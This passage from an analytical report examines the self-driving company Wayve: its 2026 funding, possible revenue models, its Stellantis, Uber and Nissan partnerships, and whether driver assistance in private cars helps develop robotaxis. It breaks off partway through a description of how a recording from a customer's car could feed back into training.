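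Regulation is an obstacle, though Mercedes-Benz later won approval for a Level 3 system. A customer's car would also need backup systems to operate at Level 4, however well the Ariya's software drives. Nissan is developing these systems for the LEAF robotaxi but has not announced them for the Elgrand.

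## The February 2026 funding round and how Wayve would earn money

Wayve can expect little licence income until the Elgrand and other cars go on sale with its software, so for now it depends mainly on investors' money. On 25 February 2026 it announced that it had raised another $1.2 billion in a Series D round led by the American venture capital firm Eclipse, London-based Balderton and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2. Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber invested again, and Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz also bought shares. The state-owned British Business Bank invested £25 million.

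The round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion "post-money", which includes the $1.2 billion that investors had just put in. They therefore valued the existing business at $7.4 billion and bought about 14 percent of the company.

Uber promised up to $300 million more if the robotaxi plan goes ahead. Wayve included this in the $1.5 billion it announced it had "secured".

### Why reports give two totals

By August 2024 Wayve had raised a little over $1.3 billion, according to AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures strategic investment from Uber to further develop autonomous vehicle tech*. The $1.2 billion brings the total to about $2.5 billion, and Uber's conditional $300 million would bring it to $2.8 billion, the total Reuters reported in February. In July, Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) described the full $2.8 billion as already raised.

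The smaller total better reflects what Wayve had received from the round, because Uber's extra money depends on deploying robotaxis, starting in London (Korosec, 2026, *Self-driving tech startup Wayve raises $1.2B from Nvidia, Uber, and three automakers*). In April, *AMD, Arm & Qualcomm extend Wayve's Series D beyond $1.2bn* (Symcox, 2026) still called Uber's extra money "potential" funding.

The companies have not published the milestones, so outsiders cannot tell whether a robotaxi with a safety operator would meet one. If it would, Wayve may already have qualified for some of the money through the supervised London service that opened in September 2026. If Uber pays only once the cars run with nobody in the driver's seat, Wayve could wait years. Neither company has announced a payment.

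The number of cities may matter too. Kendall told Reuters in February that Wayve would start robotaxi services with Uber in ten cities during 2026, though the official announcement gave no date for reaching "more than 10 markets". In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi listed the launches due by the end of the year and named only London and Tokyo for Wayve.

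Uber has used the same structure with the American carmaker Rivian. It agreed to invest $1.25 billion but committed only $300 million at the start, Catenaa reported, with the rest depending on progress towards autonomy. Paying in stages limits Uber's loss if a partner's technology arrives late. It also means Wayve cannot count on the money to get it through a delay, because Uber could withhold it then.

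### Carmakers as shareholders and customers

Nissan had already signed its production contracts when it invested. Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz bought shares first and announced their main deals later. In the February announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Stellantis's chief executive, Antonio Filosa, spoke only of "strong potential for collaboration". The Stellantis deals followed in May and June. Mercedes-Benz signed in September after several years of technical work with Wayve, according to Business Quarter's *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (2026).

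For those two, the investment looks partly like a way to stay close to a possible supplier while they made up their minds. It did not oblige them to buy anything, but all three investors had become customers by the autumn, so the shareholdings were a fairly good sign of what the carmakers intended.

A carmaker also has reason to want Wayve well funded, because people may drive a car for 15 years and its software will need fixes for much of that time. If Wayve failed, the carmaker would have to maintain a neural network it had not trained or switch the feature off. Kendall addressed this worry when he told Reuters that Wayve had a "war chest" to keep products in the market "for decades".

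As a shareholder, each carmaker also gains a little when Wayve sells to someone else. Shareholders in a private company often see more of its finances and plans than customers do, which could help a carmaker judge whether a launch date is realistic. The three carmakers have not disclosed the size of their stakes, or whether they received board seats or special rights.

These stakes are probably too small to change how the carmakers bargain. A carmaker that owned 1 percent of Wayve and paid it $500 for each of a million cars would save $50 million from a 10 percent discount and lose about $500,000 as a shareholder, so it would push for the discount. Similarly, a small gain in the value of its Wayve shares would not be enough to make Nissan welcome a contract between Wayve and Toyota.

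More serious conflicts could arise over engineers' time and confidential information. All three carmakers want launches within a few years, and Wayve has a limited number of engineers who can adapt the software to a new car. If two projects run late at the same time, Wayve has to decide which shareholder waits. It also learns about each carmaker's future models, which the other two would like to know about. Contracts can restrict access to that information, but a carmaker outside the group might still hesitate to share its plans with a company that three of its competitors partly own.

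Nvidia owns shares in Wayve and supplies chips for the LEAF robotaxi, but it also develops driving software. Khosrowshahi said in August that Nvidia had just released Alpamayo, a driving model that other companies can download, and that Uber expected to work with Nvidia in 28 cities by 2028. Nvidia can profit from selling chips even if a carmaker chooses software that competes with Wayve's.

In April, Wayve took a further $60 million from the chip companies AMD and Arm and from Qualcomm's investment arm. Kendall said carmakers needed "design choice and supply chain flexibility", Sharecast News (2026) reported. The sum is small compared with the February round, but it supports work on running the AI Driver on several makes of chip. That should make the software easier to sell to carmakers that do not want Nvidia's computers, and make Wayve less dependent on Nvidia, which is both a shareholder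 and a competitor.

### Who pays for a robotaxi

Under the February plan, carmakers build vehicles capable of Level 4 driving, Wayve supplies the AI Driver, and Uber owns and operates the fleet. The published terms omit many of the details that determine whether such a service makes money.

| Cost | Announced arrangement | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Carmakers build them; Uber owns them | The price, and who pays to develop the backup systems |
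| Driving software | Wayve supplies it | Whether Wayve charges per car, per mile or as a share of the fare |
| Depots, charging and cleaning | Uber's responsibility as operator | How much of the work Uber will give to contractors |
| Insurance | None announced | Who buys it, and who pays if the software causes a crash |
| Remote help | None announced | Who employs the people who assist a car that gets stuck |

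The first services do not follow the plan exactly. In London, Uber and Wayve use Ford Mustang Mach-Es, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, although Ford did not take part in the February round. In Tokyo, the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu will manage the fleet. Uber's promise to own and operate the cars is better understood as a general model with local variations.

Wayve does not have to buy the cars itself, but Uber expects to spend heavily. Longport's *UBER (Trans): $10bn AV bet; buybacks yield to M&A for now* summarised the plan Uber described to investors in August, which commits $10 billion over several years to stakes in software companies and to property, fleet operations and vehicles. The plan includes buying 120,000 vehicles, partly through "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer owes the manufacturer money even if it does not take the cars.

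Uber does not want to finance all of this itself for long. In late 2025 its finance chief said the company would use its own balance sheet "early on" to establish the economics of the fleets, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. It is now arranging for outside investors to finance fleets, and specialist operators are raising money too. Moove, which began by financing cars in Africa, raised $250 million in August to build the fleet infrastructure behind Uber's and Waymo's autonomous cars, according to Dina (2026), *Moove raises $250m at a $2.1bn valuation to run robotaxi fleets*. Outside capital would let Wayve's service grow faster, but a lender or fleet owner will want evidence that the cars earn enough to repay the investment, and supervised cars cannot provide much of that evidence.

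Owning the fleet also strengthens Uber's position in negotiations with Wayve. Waymo owns its cars and increasingly sells rides through its own app. It is ending its exclusive arrangements with Uber in Austin and Atlanta by early 2028, The Next Web reported. Wayve could not easily leave Uber, because it would have neither the cars nor the passengers. Uber also plans to offer rides from the Chinese company Baidu in London, and Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber did not want to depend on any one partner. If several companies' software becomes good enough, Uber can ask them to compete on price.

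### An invented example

Neither Wayve nor its customers have published a licence fee, so the following prices and quantities are invented to show how the two businesses differ.

- Private cars. Carmakers sell one million cars with the AI Driver and pay Wayve $500 for each. Wayve receives $500 million, once.
- Robotaxis. Uber runs 10,000 driverless cars. Each covers 60,000 paid miles a year, and Wayve receives 20 cents a mile. That is $12,000 per car, or $120 million a year for the fleet.

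One robotaxi brings in as much each year as the one-time income from 24 private cars. The robotaxi fleet would need a little over four years to match the income from the million private cars. If carmakers sold a million equipped cars every year, though, private cars would bring in far more than the robotaxis, and the fleet would have to grow to more than 40,000 to catch up.

Reported figures can replace some of the inputs. For the volume of private cars, one comparison is WeRide, a Chinese company that sells both driver-assistance systems and robotaxis. Its half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六個月的中期業績公告* (2026), report that it shipped about 30,000 driver-assistance systems in the second quarter of 2026. For robotaxis, Khosrowshahi said that vehicles on Uber's network often make somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s in trips a day, while WeRide's made about 21.

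| Input | Invented value | Reported figure to compare | Wayve's income with that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 1 million | WeRide's quarterly shipments, continued for a year: 120,000 | $60 million a year |
| Licence fee | $500 | None | Unknown |
| Number of robotaxis | 10,000 | Waymo's fleet in June 2026: 3,871 | $46 million a year |
| Paid miles per robotaxi | 60,000 a year | 25 to 30 trips a day, at an assumed five miles each: 46,000 to 55,000 | $91 million to $110 million a year |
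| Fee per mile | 20 cents | None | Unknown |

Each row changes only one input. Doubling any input doubles the income, so the most important ones are those that could be furthest from the truth. The mileage is fairly safe, since the reported number of trips gives a similar result. The fee per mile could easily be half or three times the invented figure. Fleet size is the weakest assumption, because Wayve has no driverless robotaxis in service and the example assumes more than twice as many as Waymo had.

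The fleet can grow that large only if the cars can run without safety operators. At an average of 15 miles an hour, 60,000 paid miles take 4,000 hours. At $25 an hour, another invented figure, an operator would add $100,000 a year to the cost of each car. That is more than eight times Wayve's fee, and it excludes the hours spent waiting for passengers. Uber might accept that cost for a few dozen cars while the software improves, but it would have no reason to buy 10,000.

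A large private-car business depends on carmakers launching on time and customers wanting the feature, not on driverless operation. Nissan and Mercedes-Benz could therefore make Wayve a substantial supplier even if its robotaxis remained supervised for years. The main risk is that the fee could end up well below $500 if several suppliers offer similar software or carmakers include it as standard in cheap models.

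WeRide's results also show how far costs can exceed revenue. It had more than 1,800 robotaxis by the end of July and contracts to put its driver-assistance software into over 30 car models. It still lost $116 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $51 million, and spent $118 million on research and development alone. More encouragingly for Wayve, WeRide's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales) rose from 31 to 37 percent, partly because driver-assistance software is relatively profitable. Even with a good margin on each licence, Wayve could need to sell a great many to pay for its research.

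### Losses, cash and later funding

Wayve's latest reported accounts predate the February 2026 funding round. Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025) reported a pre-tax loss of £62 million for the year to 31 August 2024, with no material revenue. City AM reported losses of £41 million for the previous year and £23.5 million for the year before that.

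The same balance sheet showed that Wayve had £887 million in the bank and about £13 million of liabilities, according to the business-data site Endole. In February 2026 Kendall said the company still had the "vast majority" of its 2024 funding.

Filings listed in Companies House's *Company Overview for WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD (10924127)* show that Wayve then moved the end of its financial year from August to December 2025. The next accounts cover 16 months, so multiplying the loss by three-quarters gives a 12-month figure to compare with the £62 million. These accounts will probably include little licence revenue, because Nissan signed its contracts only three weeks before the period ended.

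Costs have risen. Wayve had 263 employees in August 2024 and about 650 a year later. If losses rose in proportion, they would have reached roughly £150 million a year. On that basis, Wayve would have had around £1.5 billion after the February round, excluding Uber's conditional money. That would cover ten years of losses at £150 million a year, or five at £300 million. This is ample for a company waiting for its first production cars, but Wayve will need revenue to keep products in the market for decades.

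Computing is one reason the higher figure may be more accurate. In November 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a multi-year contract to supply Wayve with Nvidia processors for training, evaluation and simulation, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Agrees to Supply Cloud Computing for Wayve's AI Driver*. The price is undisclosed. Wayve also uses Microsoft's cloud service, so two of its investors get some of their money back as sales.

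Apart from the chip companies' $60 million, the other large transaction since February was an employee share sale, which brought Wayve no new capital. According to *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale* (Young, 2026), employees began selling $85 million of their shares in July through the London Stock Exchange's market for private companies, the first employee sale there. *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation* (Prior, 2026) reports that the sale valued Wayve at almost the same level as in February. Kendall has described a public listing as a long-term plan and said Wayve must do a lot of work first.

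## Stellantis: hands-free driving in May 2026, robotaxis in June 2026

Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Ram, Peugeot, Fiat, Vauxhall and several other car brands, bought shares in Wayve in February 2026. An agreement with Wayve on driver assistance in private cars followed on 21 May, and a memorandum of understanding with Wayve and Uber on robotaxis followed on 17 June.

### Hands-free driving from 2028

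Stellantis plans to build the Wayve AI Driver into STLA AutoDrive, its own driver-assistance platform. The car would drive door to door, on city streets and motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. The product is L2++, so the driver must still watch the road, as Claims Journal's *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch* (2026) reported. In its release, Stellantis set a 2028 target for the first vehicle, in North America, but did not name a model.

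Ned Curic, the company's chief engineering and technology officer, was no more specific when Stellantis (2026) presented its plans to investors in Michigan that day. He promised the service on "North American products", which could include Jeeps or Ram pickups.

The AI Driver will depend on technology from other suppliers and from Stellantis itself.

| Part | Supplier | What it does | Announced launch |
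|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve AI Driver | Wayve | Turns sensor data into a driving plan | 2028, in North America |
| STLA AutoDrive | Stellantis | Connects the driving software to the car and the person supervising it | 2027 |
| STLA Brain | Stellantis | Provides the central electronics and software, with over-the-air updates | 2027 in Europe, 2028 in the United States |
| Snapdragon chips | Qualcomm | Do the computing | With Stellantis's next-generation vehicles |

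STLA Brain should reach the United States in the same year as the AI Driver. The AI Driver probably needs it, so a delay to Stellantis's electronics would probably also delay Wayve's licence income.

Qualcomm is a less straightforward partner than the table suggests, because it also sells a driver-assistance package that overlaps with Wayve's. Its investment arm had put money into Wayve in April, but Qualcomm (2026) also announced that Stellantis would use this package, Snapdragon Ride Pilot, which ranges from basic safety functions to hands-free Level 2+ driving "and beyond". The companies have not explained how they will divide the work. Ride Pilot might handle functions such as emergency braking in the same cars as the AI Driver, or cheaper models might have Ride Pilot alone, which would confine Wayve to the more expensive ones.

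It is unclear whether the May agreement is binding. Stellantis and Wayve called it a "strategic technology partnership", whereas Nissan and Wayve had announced definitive agreements. But Stellantis's announcement with Wayve left out the non-binding notice that appeared in the Qualcomm announcement on the same day and in the robotaxi announcement in June. Stellantis seems careful to include such notices, so the omission suggests a somewhat firmer commitment. It doesn't show that Stellantis must buy any licences.

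The companies have not published a sales target for the Wayve system. Chief executive Antonio Filosa told investors that 35 percent of the cars Stellantis sells each year would have its new STLA technologies by 2030. Stellantis sold 1.5 million vehicles in North America in 2025, so the same share there would be about 525,000 a year. Wayve's part would be smaller, because AutoDrive also includes simpler Level 2 systems. If a fifth of those cars had the AI Driver, at a hypothetical licence fee of $500 per car, Wayve would receive a little over $50 million a year. That is less than Wayve lost in the year to August 2024, before it began to expand quickly.

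The public evidence of technical progress is encouraging but thin. Kendall said the companies had a prototype running in less than two months. Some investors had apparently tried the system the day before the announcement without knowing whose software it was. "We didn't tell you what you're driving," Curic told them. The two companies presented further progress at an Italian technology event in October, according to Italpress' *Stellantis e Wayve, la guida con l'intelligenza artificiale ora è più vicina* (2026).

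Two months is fast, and it supports Kendall's claim that Wayve can adapt its base model cheaply to a new car. But a prototype only has to work with engineers nearby. For a production car, Stellantis must also show that the system can handle a dirty camera, a loaded roof rack or a driver who has stopped paying attention, in every version it sells.

### Why Stellantis bought the software

Stellantis had intended to develop this technology itself. In 2021 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive, said AutoDrive would arrive in 2024 as one of three core technology platforms. The company aimed to earn €20 billion a year from software products and subscriptions by the end of the decade.

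In February 2025 Stellantis presented AutoDrive 1.0, an in-house Level 3 system. S&P Global reported that the system would let drivers look away from the road at up to 60 km/h, mainly in stop-and-go traffic. Stellantis said they could watch films, catch up on emails or read.

Three people familiar with the project told Reuters that Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 driver-assistance system because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). Stellantis confirmed that it had not launched the system, but said the technology was "available and ready to be deployed" and blamed limited demand.

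The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a system can work and still cost more than buyers will pay. They still differ on whether Stellantis might launch the system, which the three sources did not expect. Although the sources were anonymous, Stellantis's later decision to lead with a supervised system from Wayve fits their account better.

The Level 3 system was also an awkward product. It would have worked only in slow traffic, yet the car had to be able to drive itself until the driver took over, because the driver could look away. An L2++ system can be useful for the whole journey and takes less engineering, because the driver has to keep watching the road and the carmaker can rely on them to catch mistakes.

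In August 2025, before turning to Wayve, Stellantis was relying on aiMotive, an automated-driving and simulation company it had bought in 2022, for the next generation of AutoDrive. By May 2026 it had signed a non-binding letter of intent for aiMotive to join Qualcomm.

Curic told investors that the new policy was a way to spend capital efficiently. Stellantis would pay for the work that distinguishes its cars, such as fitting the system to the vehicle and designing how the driver uses it, and would find partners for "AI driving models". In October, *Stellantis et Wayve* (Tessier, 2026) reported Filosa's view that the partnership could reduce the cost and time of developing L2++.

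Curic mentioned a much larger saving, a 70 percent cut in system cost, for Stellantis's existing Level 2 system. That system is also gaining automatic lane changes, towing support and eight times as much road coverage. The cut is therefore weak evidence about Wayve's price, and it may even make Wayve's system harder to sell. If the basic system becomes cheap and works on most main roads, Stellantis will have to persuade buyers to pay extra for assistance on city streets.

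Buying the software also has a longer-term drawback. If aiMotive leaves, Stellantis will have fewer engineers of its own who could replace Wayve's model or judge whether a problem lies in the model or in the car, which should make Wayve harder to drop. But aiMotive's departure would give Qualcomm a team with experience of Stellantis's cars, strengthening the supplier best placed to compete for Wayve's share of the work.

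### What the June memorandum promises

On 17 June 2026, Stellantis, Wayve and Uber announced that they would "jointly explore the development and deployment" of Level 4 robotaxis around the world. The announcement's title, *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Scale Robotaxis Globally*, implies a firmer commitment than the memorandum, which Stellantis (2026) described as non-binding and as a framework for later agreements on technology development, licensing, production and vehicle procurement.

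| Subject | What the companies intend | What later contracts would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Technology development | Work together on integration, testing and validation | Who pays, and what the vehicle must be able to do |
| Licensing | Wayve supplies the driving software | The fee, and who is responsible for faults |
| Production | Stellantis designs and builds the vehicles | The model, the factory and the starting date |
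| Vehicle procurement | Uber offers the vehicles on its network | The buyer, the number of vehicles and the price |

The companies said they hoped to serve cities in Europe, North America and beyond. They did not name a first city for Stellantis's vehicles or promise a launch date.

Each of the later contracts depends on the others. Stellantis has little reason to reserve factory capacity until somebody orders vehicles. Uber, which expects to own the fleets, has little reason to order thousands of vehicles until the software can drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Wayve cannot finish testing its software for the vehicle until Stellantis has chosen the sensors, computer and brakes. A memorandum lets engineers start on these problems before any company takes the financial risk, and lets any of the companies withdraw.

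Vimal (2026), in *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services*, reported the agreement accurately as non-binding and exploratory. Several other accounts made it sound like a launch plan:

- Autocar's *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms* reported that Stellantis would supply vehicles for trials starting in 2026 in ten cities, including London. The memorandum contains no such commitment.
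- OECD's *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Deploy Global Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an AI-generated summary, included London and Tokyo among the cities where the three companies would deploy robotaxis. Those cities belong to a separate plan between Wayve and Uber, which uses Fords in London and Nissans in Tokyo.
- Procurement Magazine's *Stellantis* stated that "the entire fleet will be launched" through Uber. No fleet existed, and Stellantis remained free to supply other companies.

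The first two mistakes probably come from one sentence in the announcement that listed the companies' existing relationships, including Wayve and Uber's plan for "London, Tokyo, and ten other cities around the world starting this year". A hurried reader could easily take that as the timetable for Stellantis. The companies also encouraged such misreadings by writing that Stellantis "will" manufacture vehicles at scale and that Uber "will" deploy them, and by leaving the non-binding notice until the end.

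### What makes a vehicle L4-ready

L4-Ready Platform is Stellantis's name for vehicles built with the sensors and backup systems needed for driverless operation. In 2025 the company used the term AV-Ready Platform, apparently for the same idea. It offered the ride-hailing company Bolt two versions, one built on its medium-size electric van and the other on its STLA Small car platform, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

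The enthusiasts' site Passionnément Citroën described backup braking and steering, and provision for lidar, cameras and radar. Stellantis and its partners add high-performance computing and preparation for heavy commercial use.

| Component | Ordinary car or van | L4-Ready Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | The driver notices a fault and can use the parking brake | A backup system can stop the vehicle |
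| Steering | The driver can hold the wheel and correct the course | A backup system can keep the vehicle under control |
| Sensors | A few cameras and radars support the driver, who does most of the looking | Built-in sensors have to cover everything a driver would check |
| Computer | Runs driver assistance and can hand back control | Has to run the full driving software without relying on a person |
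| Durability | Suits a vehicle that spends most of the day parked | Suits a vehicle that works for most of the day |

As in Nissan's LEAF robotaxi, the backup brakes and steering are useful only if a computer and a power supply keep running after a fault. Stellantis has promised "safety and redundancy", but it hasn't published enough detail to show whether power and computing also have complete backups.

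Durability matters because robotaxis have to earn back the cost of all this equipment. A robotaxi that covers 60,000 paid miles in a year travels as far as a private car driven 10,000 miles a year does in six years. Its doors, seats, tyres and suspension wear out sooner, and the owner loses fares every day it is in a workshop.

Autocar reported that Stellantis had also designed STLA One, a car platform due in 2027, to accommodate robotaxis. STLA One will replace five platforms and should support more than 30 models by 2035. Some of its planned features would suit a robotaxi, including steer-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, and an 800-volt electrical system that allows fast charging. If Stellantis builds two million vehicles on the platform, as it intends, robotaxi buyers could get most of their vehicles' parts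 at mass-market prices.

Stellantis's best contribution to the partnership is probably its ability to install the wiring, mounting points and backup systems at the factory. A company that converts finished cars has to buy them, take them apart and add equipment that the original designers never planned for. The saving depends on volume, though, because building a few hundred robotaxis would still be an expensive interruption on a production line designed for ordinary cars.

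An L4-Ready vehicle still needs driving software, evidence that the software is safe in that particular vehicle, and permission to operate before it can drive itself on the road. Stellantis (2026) planned to exhibit an L4-Ready robotaxi in London on the day of the June announcement, at an event where Curic and Kendall were also due to speak. A vehicle on an exhibition stand does not show how it behaves in traffic.

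### Two announcements on one day

Wayve, Stellantis and Uber have not announced a binding contract or a vehicle order under the June memorandum. The main development since then has been a French project that Stellantis and its partners announced on 23 October 2026 at an autonomous vehicle conference in Paris.

The project combines L4-Ready Platforms with the AI Driver. The vehicles will use Nvidia's Hyperion computers and sensors, and Wayve will integrate Nvidia's Halos safety software, according to Borsa Italiana's *Stellantis*. The companies want to work with the French government on how to introduce the technology safely, and develop it with local partners. *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* (Popa, 2026) also describes a collaboration between the three companies and the government, while *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s'allient pour déployer des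 véhicules autonomes* (Kapela, 2026) includes Uber as well.

The project makes the June plan more concrete by specifying a country and a computer and adding a government willing to help. But it is another collaboration, and no one has announced a purchase of vehicles.

On the same day, Stellantis announced a different robotaxi project in Greater Paris with the metropolitan authority and Bolt, which competes with Uber. WebWire's *Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis, together, aim to bring autonomous* describes a pilot from 2028 in up to five municipalities north-west of the city, growing to about 30 by 2030. The partners have applied to join a European Commission programme and still need permission to operate. Stellantis would again provide L4-Ready vehicles, and the computers and safety system would again be Nvidia's, but the partners named Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi developer,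 as the potential supplier of the driving software.

Stellantis offered the same kind of vehicle, with the same Nvidia equipment, to two competing ride-hailing companies and two competing software companies on the same day.

### Stellantis's other partners

Stellantis had been working with Pony.ai for a year by then. Stellantis (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with the company on 17 October 2025. Leggett (2025) reported that they planned to start with test vehicles based on the electric Peugeot e-Traveller in Luxembourg and expand gradually to other European cities from 2026.

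Later that month Stellantis announced a collaboration on Level 4 vehicles with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Nvidia has its own driving software, so the group could in principle build a robotaxi for Uber without Wayve.

| Partners | Likely driving software | Vehicle | Stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Pony.ai | Electric medium-size van | Tests in Luxembourg, then other European cities from 2026 |
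| Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn | Nvidia | L4-ready vehicles | Develop Level 4 vehicles together |
| Bolt | Pony.ai is the potential supplier for Greater Paris | Electric van and STLA Small | European trials from 2026; Greater Paris from 2028 |
| Wayve and Uber | Wayve | L4-Ready Platforms | Explore robotaxis worldwide; no launch date |
| Wayve, Nvidia and the French government | Wayve | L4-Ready Platforms | Deploy Level 4 vehicles in France and the rest of Europe |

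One reason for Stellantis to work with several suppliers is that it does not know whose software will be ready first, or which one regulators will approve in each country. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 40 percent chance of running a driverless service in Europe by 2030. If their chances were independent, working with all three instead of one would raise Stellantis's chance of taking part from 40 percent to 78 percent.

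The real benefit is smaller, because some delays would affect all three suppliers. European rules might change slowly, or the L4-Ready vehicle might be late. Still, the suppliers differ in technology, experience and political risk. For example, a European government might prefer Wayve to a Chinese company, while Pony.ai has more experience with robotaxi services.

Stellantis can also sell more vehicles if they work with any company's software. The June panel at which Curic and Kendall were due to speak had "software-agnostic" in its title. Nvidia's equipment makes this approach more practical because, if Wayve and Pony.ai can both use the same computer and sensors, Stellantis can develop one vehicle for both and avoid redesigning it when a customer changes software supplier.

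But only part of the cost is shared, because evidence that Pony.ai's software can drive a van safely cannot simply be reused for Wayve's. As a hypothetical example, suppose Stellantis spends $200 million developing the L4-ready vehicle and sells 20,000 of them. That comes to $10,000 per vehicle, whichever software each one uses. If integrating and testing each company's software costs $50 million, that adds $2,500 per vehicle when all 20,000 use the same software, but $10,000 when four suppliers share the volume equally.

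The arrangement also gives each partner less reason to make a special effort. Wayve would take a risk by assigning its best engineers to a Stellantis van for two years, because Stellantis could then sell most of the vans with Pony.ai's software. Uber might hesitate to pay for changes to a vehicle that Bolt could also buy. When Stellantis's engineers are short of time, they have to decide whose problem to fix first.

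The case for hedging seems stronger at this early stage. Memoranda cost little, and it would be premature to choose one supplier before any of them has driven an L4-Ready vehicle in a European city with no one on board. The case weakens once Stellantis has to pay for testing and production. It could still use several suppliers by giving each a different region or type of vehicle, but it would have to promise each enough sales to justify the work.

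Wayve and Uber are hedging as well. Wayve has a robotaxi project with Nissan, and Uber's carmaker partners also include Lucid, Rivian and Volkswagen, according to InsideEVs' *Uber, Stellantis, And Wayve Want To Blanket The World In Robotaxis*. Wayve's software could therefore spread across Uber's network without Uber buying a Stellantis vehicle.

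## Whether driver assistance in private cars helps build a robotaxi

Nissan and Stellantis each want Wayve's software for private cars that their owners supervise and for robotaxis that will eventually need no supervision. Alex Kendall expects driver assistance to help Wayve build the robotaxi software. Under his 2024 plan, Wayve would sell driver assistance first to gain revenue, data and public trust, and then "train and validate full autonomy with data from a global install base", Auto Express reported.

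Kendall has made the same case elsewhere. He told Balderton, a venture capital firm that has invested in Wayve, that it was important not to "jump suddenly to full-on automation". Engineering New Zealand, a professional body, quoted him as saying that data from large-scale driver assistance could help make the system "truly driverless".

Driver assistance in private cars could help build a robotaxi through shared software, driving data, cheaper hardware and money. Each of these could help even if the others didn't. The data could serve two separate purposes, training a car to drive better and proving that it doesn't need supervision.

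### One model for both products

Wayve said in a February 2026 funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, that the same foundation model powers everything from hands-off assistance to driverless operation. Much of what the model learns should be useful for both. For example, Nissan's prototype waited at roadworks in Tokyo when a worker with a lit wand held it back, and a robotaxi should do the same.

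The speed of the Nissan project supports the claim. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve first drove in Tokyo, and first had access to Nissan's vehicle, only four months before the media rides of September 2025. That would hardly have been enough time to build separate software for a new country and a new set of sensors.

But the foundation model is too large to run in a car, so Wayve distils it, which means training a smaller network to imitate the large one. The Elgrand and the LEAF robotaxi may therefore run different networks on different computers, and a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

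The two products also need different skills. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that dropping off a passenger takes a lot of judgement. The car shouldn't block a driveway, and double parking may be acceptable only for a quick stop. In a private car, the owner can decide where to stop. Supervised software can leave other confusing situations to the driver too, so its engineers have less reason to teach it to handle them.

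### The 500-city tests

Wayve's broadest evidence that one model can work in many places comes from its 2025 tour, the AI-500 Roadshow. The tour tested what the company calls zero-shot driving, which means driving in a city without training or tuning the software for that city. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities, which took 90 days. By then the cars had driven for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of it in dense urban areas. They had driven around Alpine hairpin bends, through storms in Montana and along the back streets of Yokohama without detailed maps.

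The final total was 506 cities, according to Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026). Wayve had no earlier driving data from 219 of them, less than 10 kilometres from 260 and less than 100 kilometres from "a further 81". These figures add up to 560, so the groups probably overlap. If the 260 include the 219 with no data, Wayve had more than 100 kilometres of data from about 165 cities.

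The 219 cities are therefore the strictest test, but they vary in difficulty. A German town that is new to the software may look much like Stuttgart, where Wayve has a test fleet.

Wayve's published accounts leave out the measures that would show how well the cars drove:

- how often the supervisor took over, and why
- how far the cars drove in each city, and who chose the routes
- how many crashes or near misses there were
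- how the results compared with human drivers, or with Wayve's own results in London

Without knowing how often a human took over, "drove in 506 cities" could describe anything from near-perfect trips to a takeover every few minutes. Driving in a new place does seem to affect performance. When Wayve earlier moved into the United States, its software needed 500 hours of local data to match its British performance, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*.

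The distance was also short by road safety standards. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour, 10,000 hours is 200,000 miles, which an ordinary driver might cover without a serious crash.

For a carmaker, the tour is still encouraging. Nissan wants to sell the same system in hundreds of towns, and its customers will be at the wheel to correct mistakes. A robotaxi company can start with one city, but the software must be extremely reliable there.

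### Following one event from a customer's car

Wayve would want to train its software on recordings of rare road events, because recordings of ordinary driving contain so few of them. Suppose a rolled-up carpet slides off a lorry in front of an Elgrand running Wayve's software. The software brakes late, so the driver takes over and steers round the carpet. The recording has to pass through six steps before the improvement reaches other cars.

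1. Consent. The video shows number plates, faces and the family's route home, so privacy law limits what the companies can do with it. Nissan would normally write the terms, because the owner is Nissan's customer.

2. Selection. The car cannot send everything it records. If each of 11 cameras, the number on Nissan's prototypes, produces five megabits of compressed video a second, an hour of driving comes to about 25 gigabytes. Half a million cars driving for an hour a day would produce 12 petabytes daily. The car therefore needs a rule for what to keep, such as any moment when the driver takes over. Wayve can write the rule, but Nissan has to agree to install it. The carpet would qualify. A near miss that neither the driver nor the software noticed might not.

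3. Upload. Thirty seconds of video from all the cameras is about 200 megabytes. It travels over the car's mobile connection to servers that Nissan chooses or approves, and somebody has to pay for the data.

4. Training. Wayve looks for similar scenes, perhaps generates variations with a world model, and includes them in the next round of training. Wayve controls this step, provided its contract allows it to add Nissan's recordings to the shared base model.

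5. Simulation. Wayve reruns the event to check that the new network brakes earlier. It also reruns many other scenes, in case the network has started braking for harmless shadows. Simply replaying the recording would not be enough, because the cars behind would carry on as if the Elgrand had braked late. Nissan will probably want to run its own tests as well.

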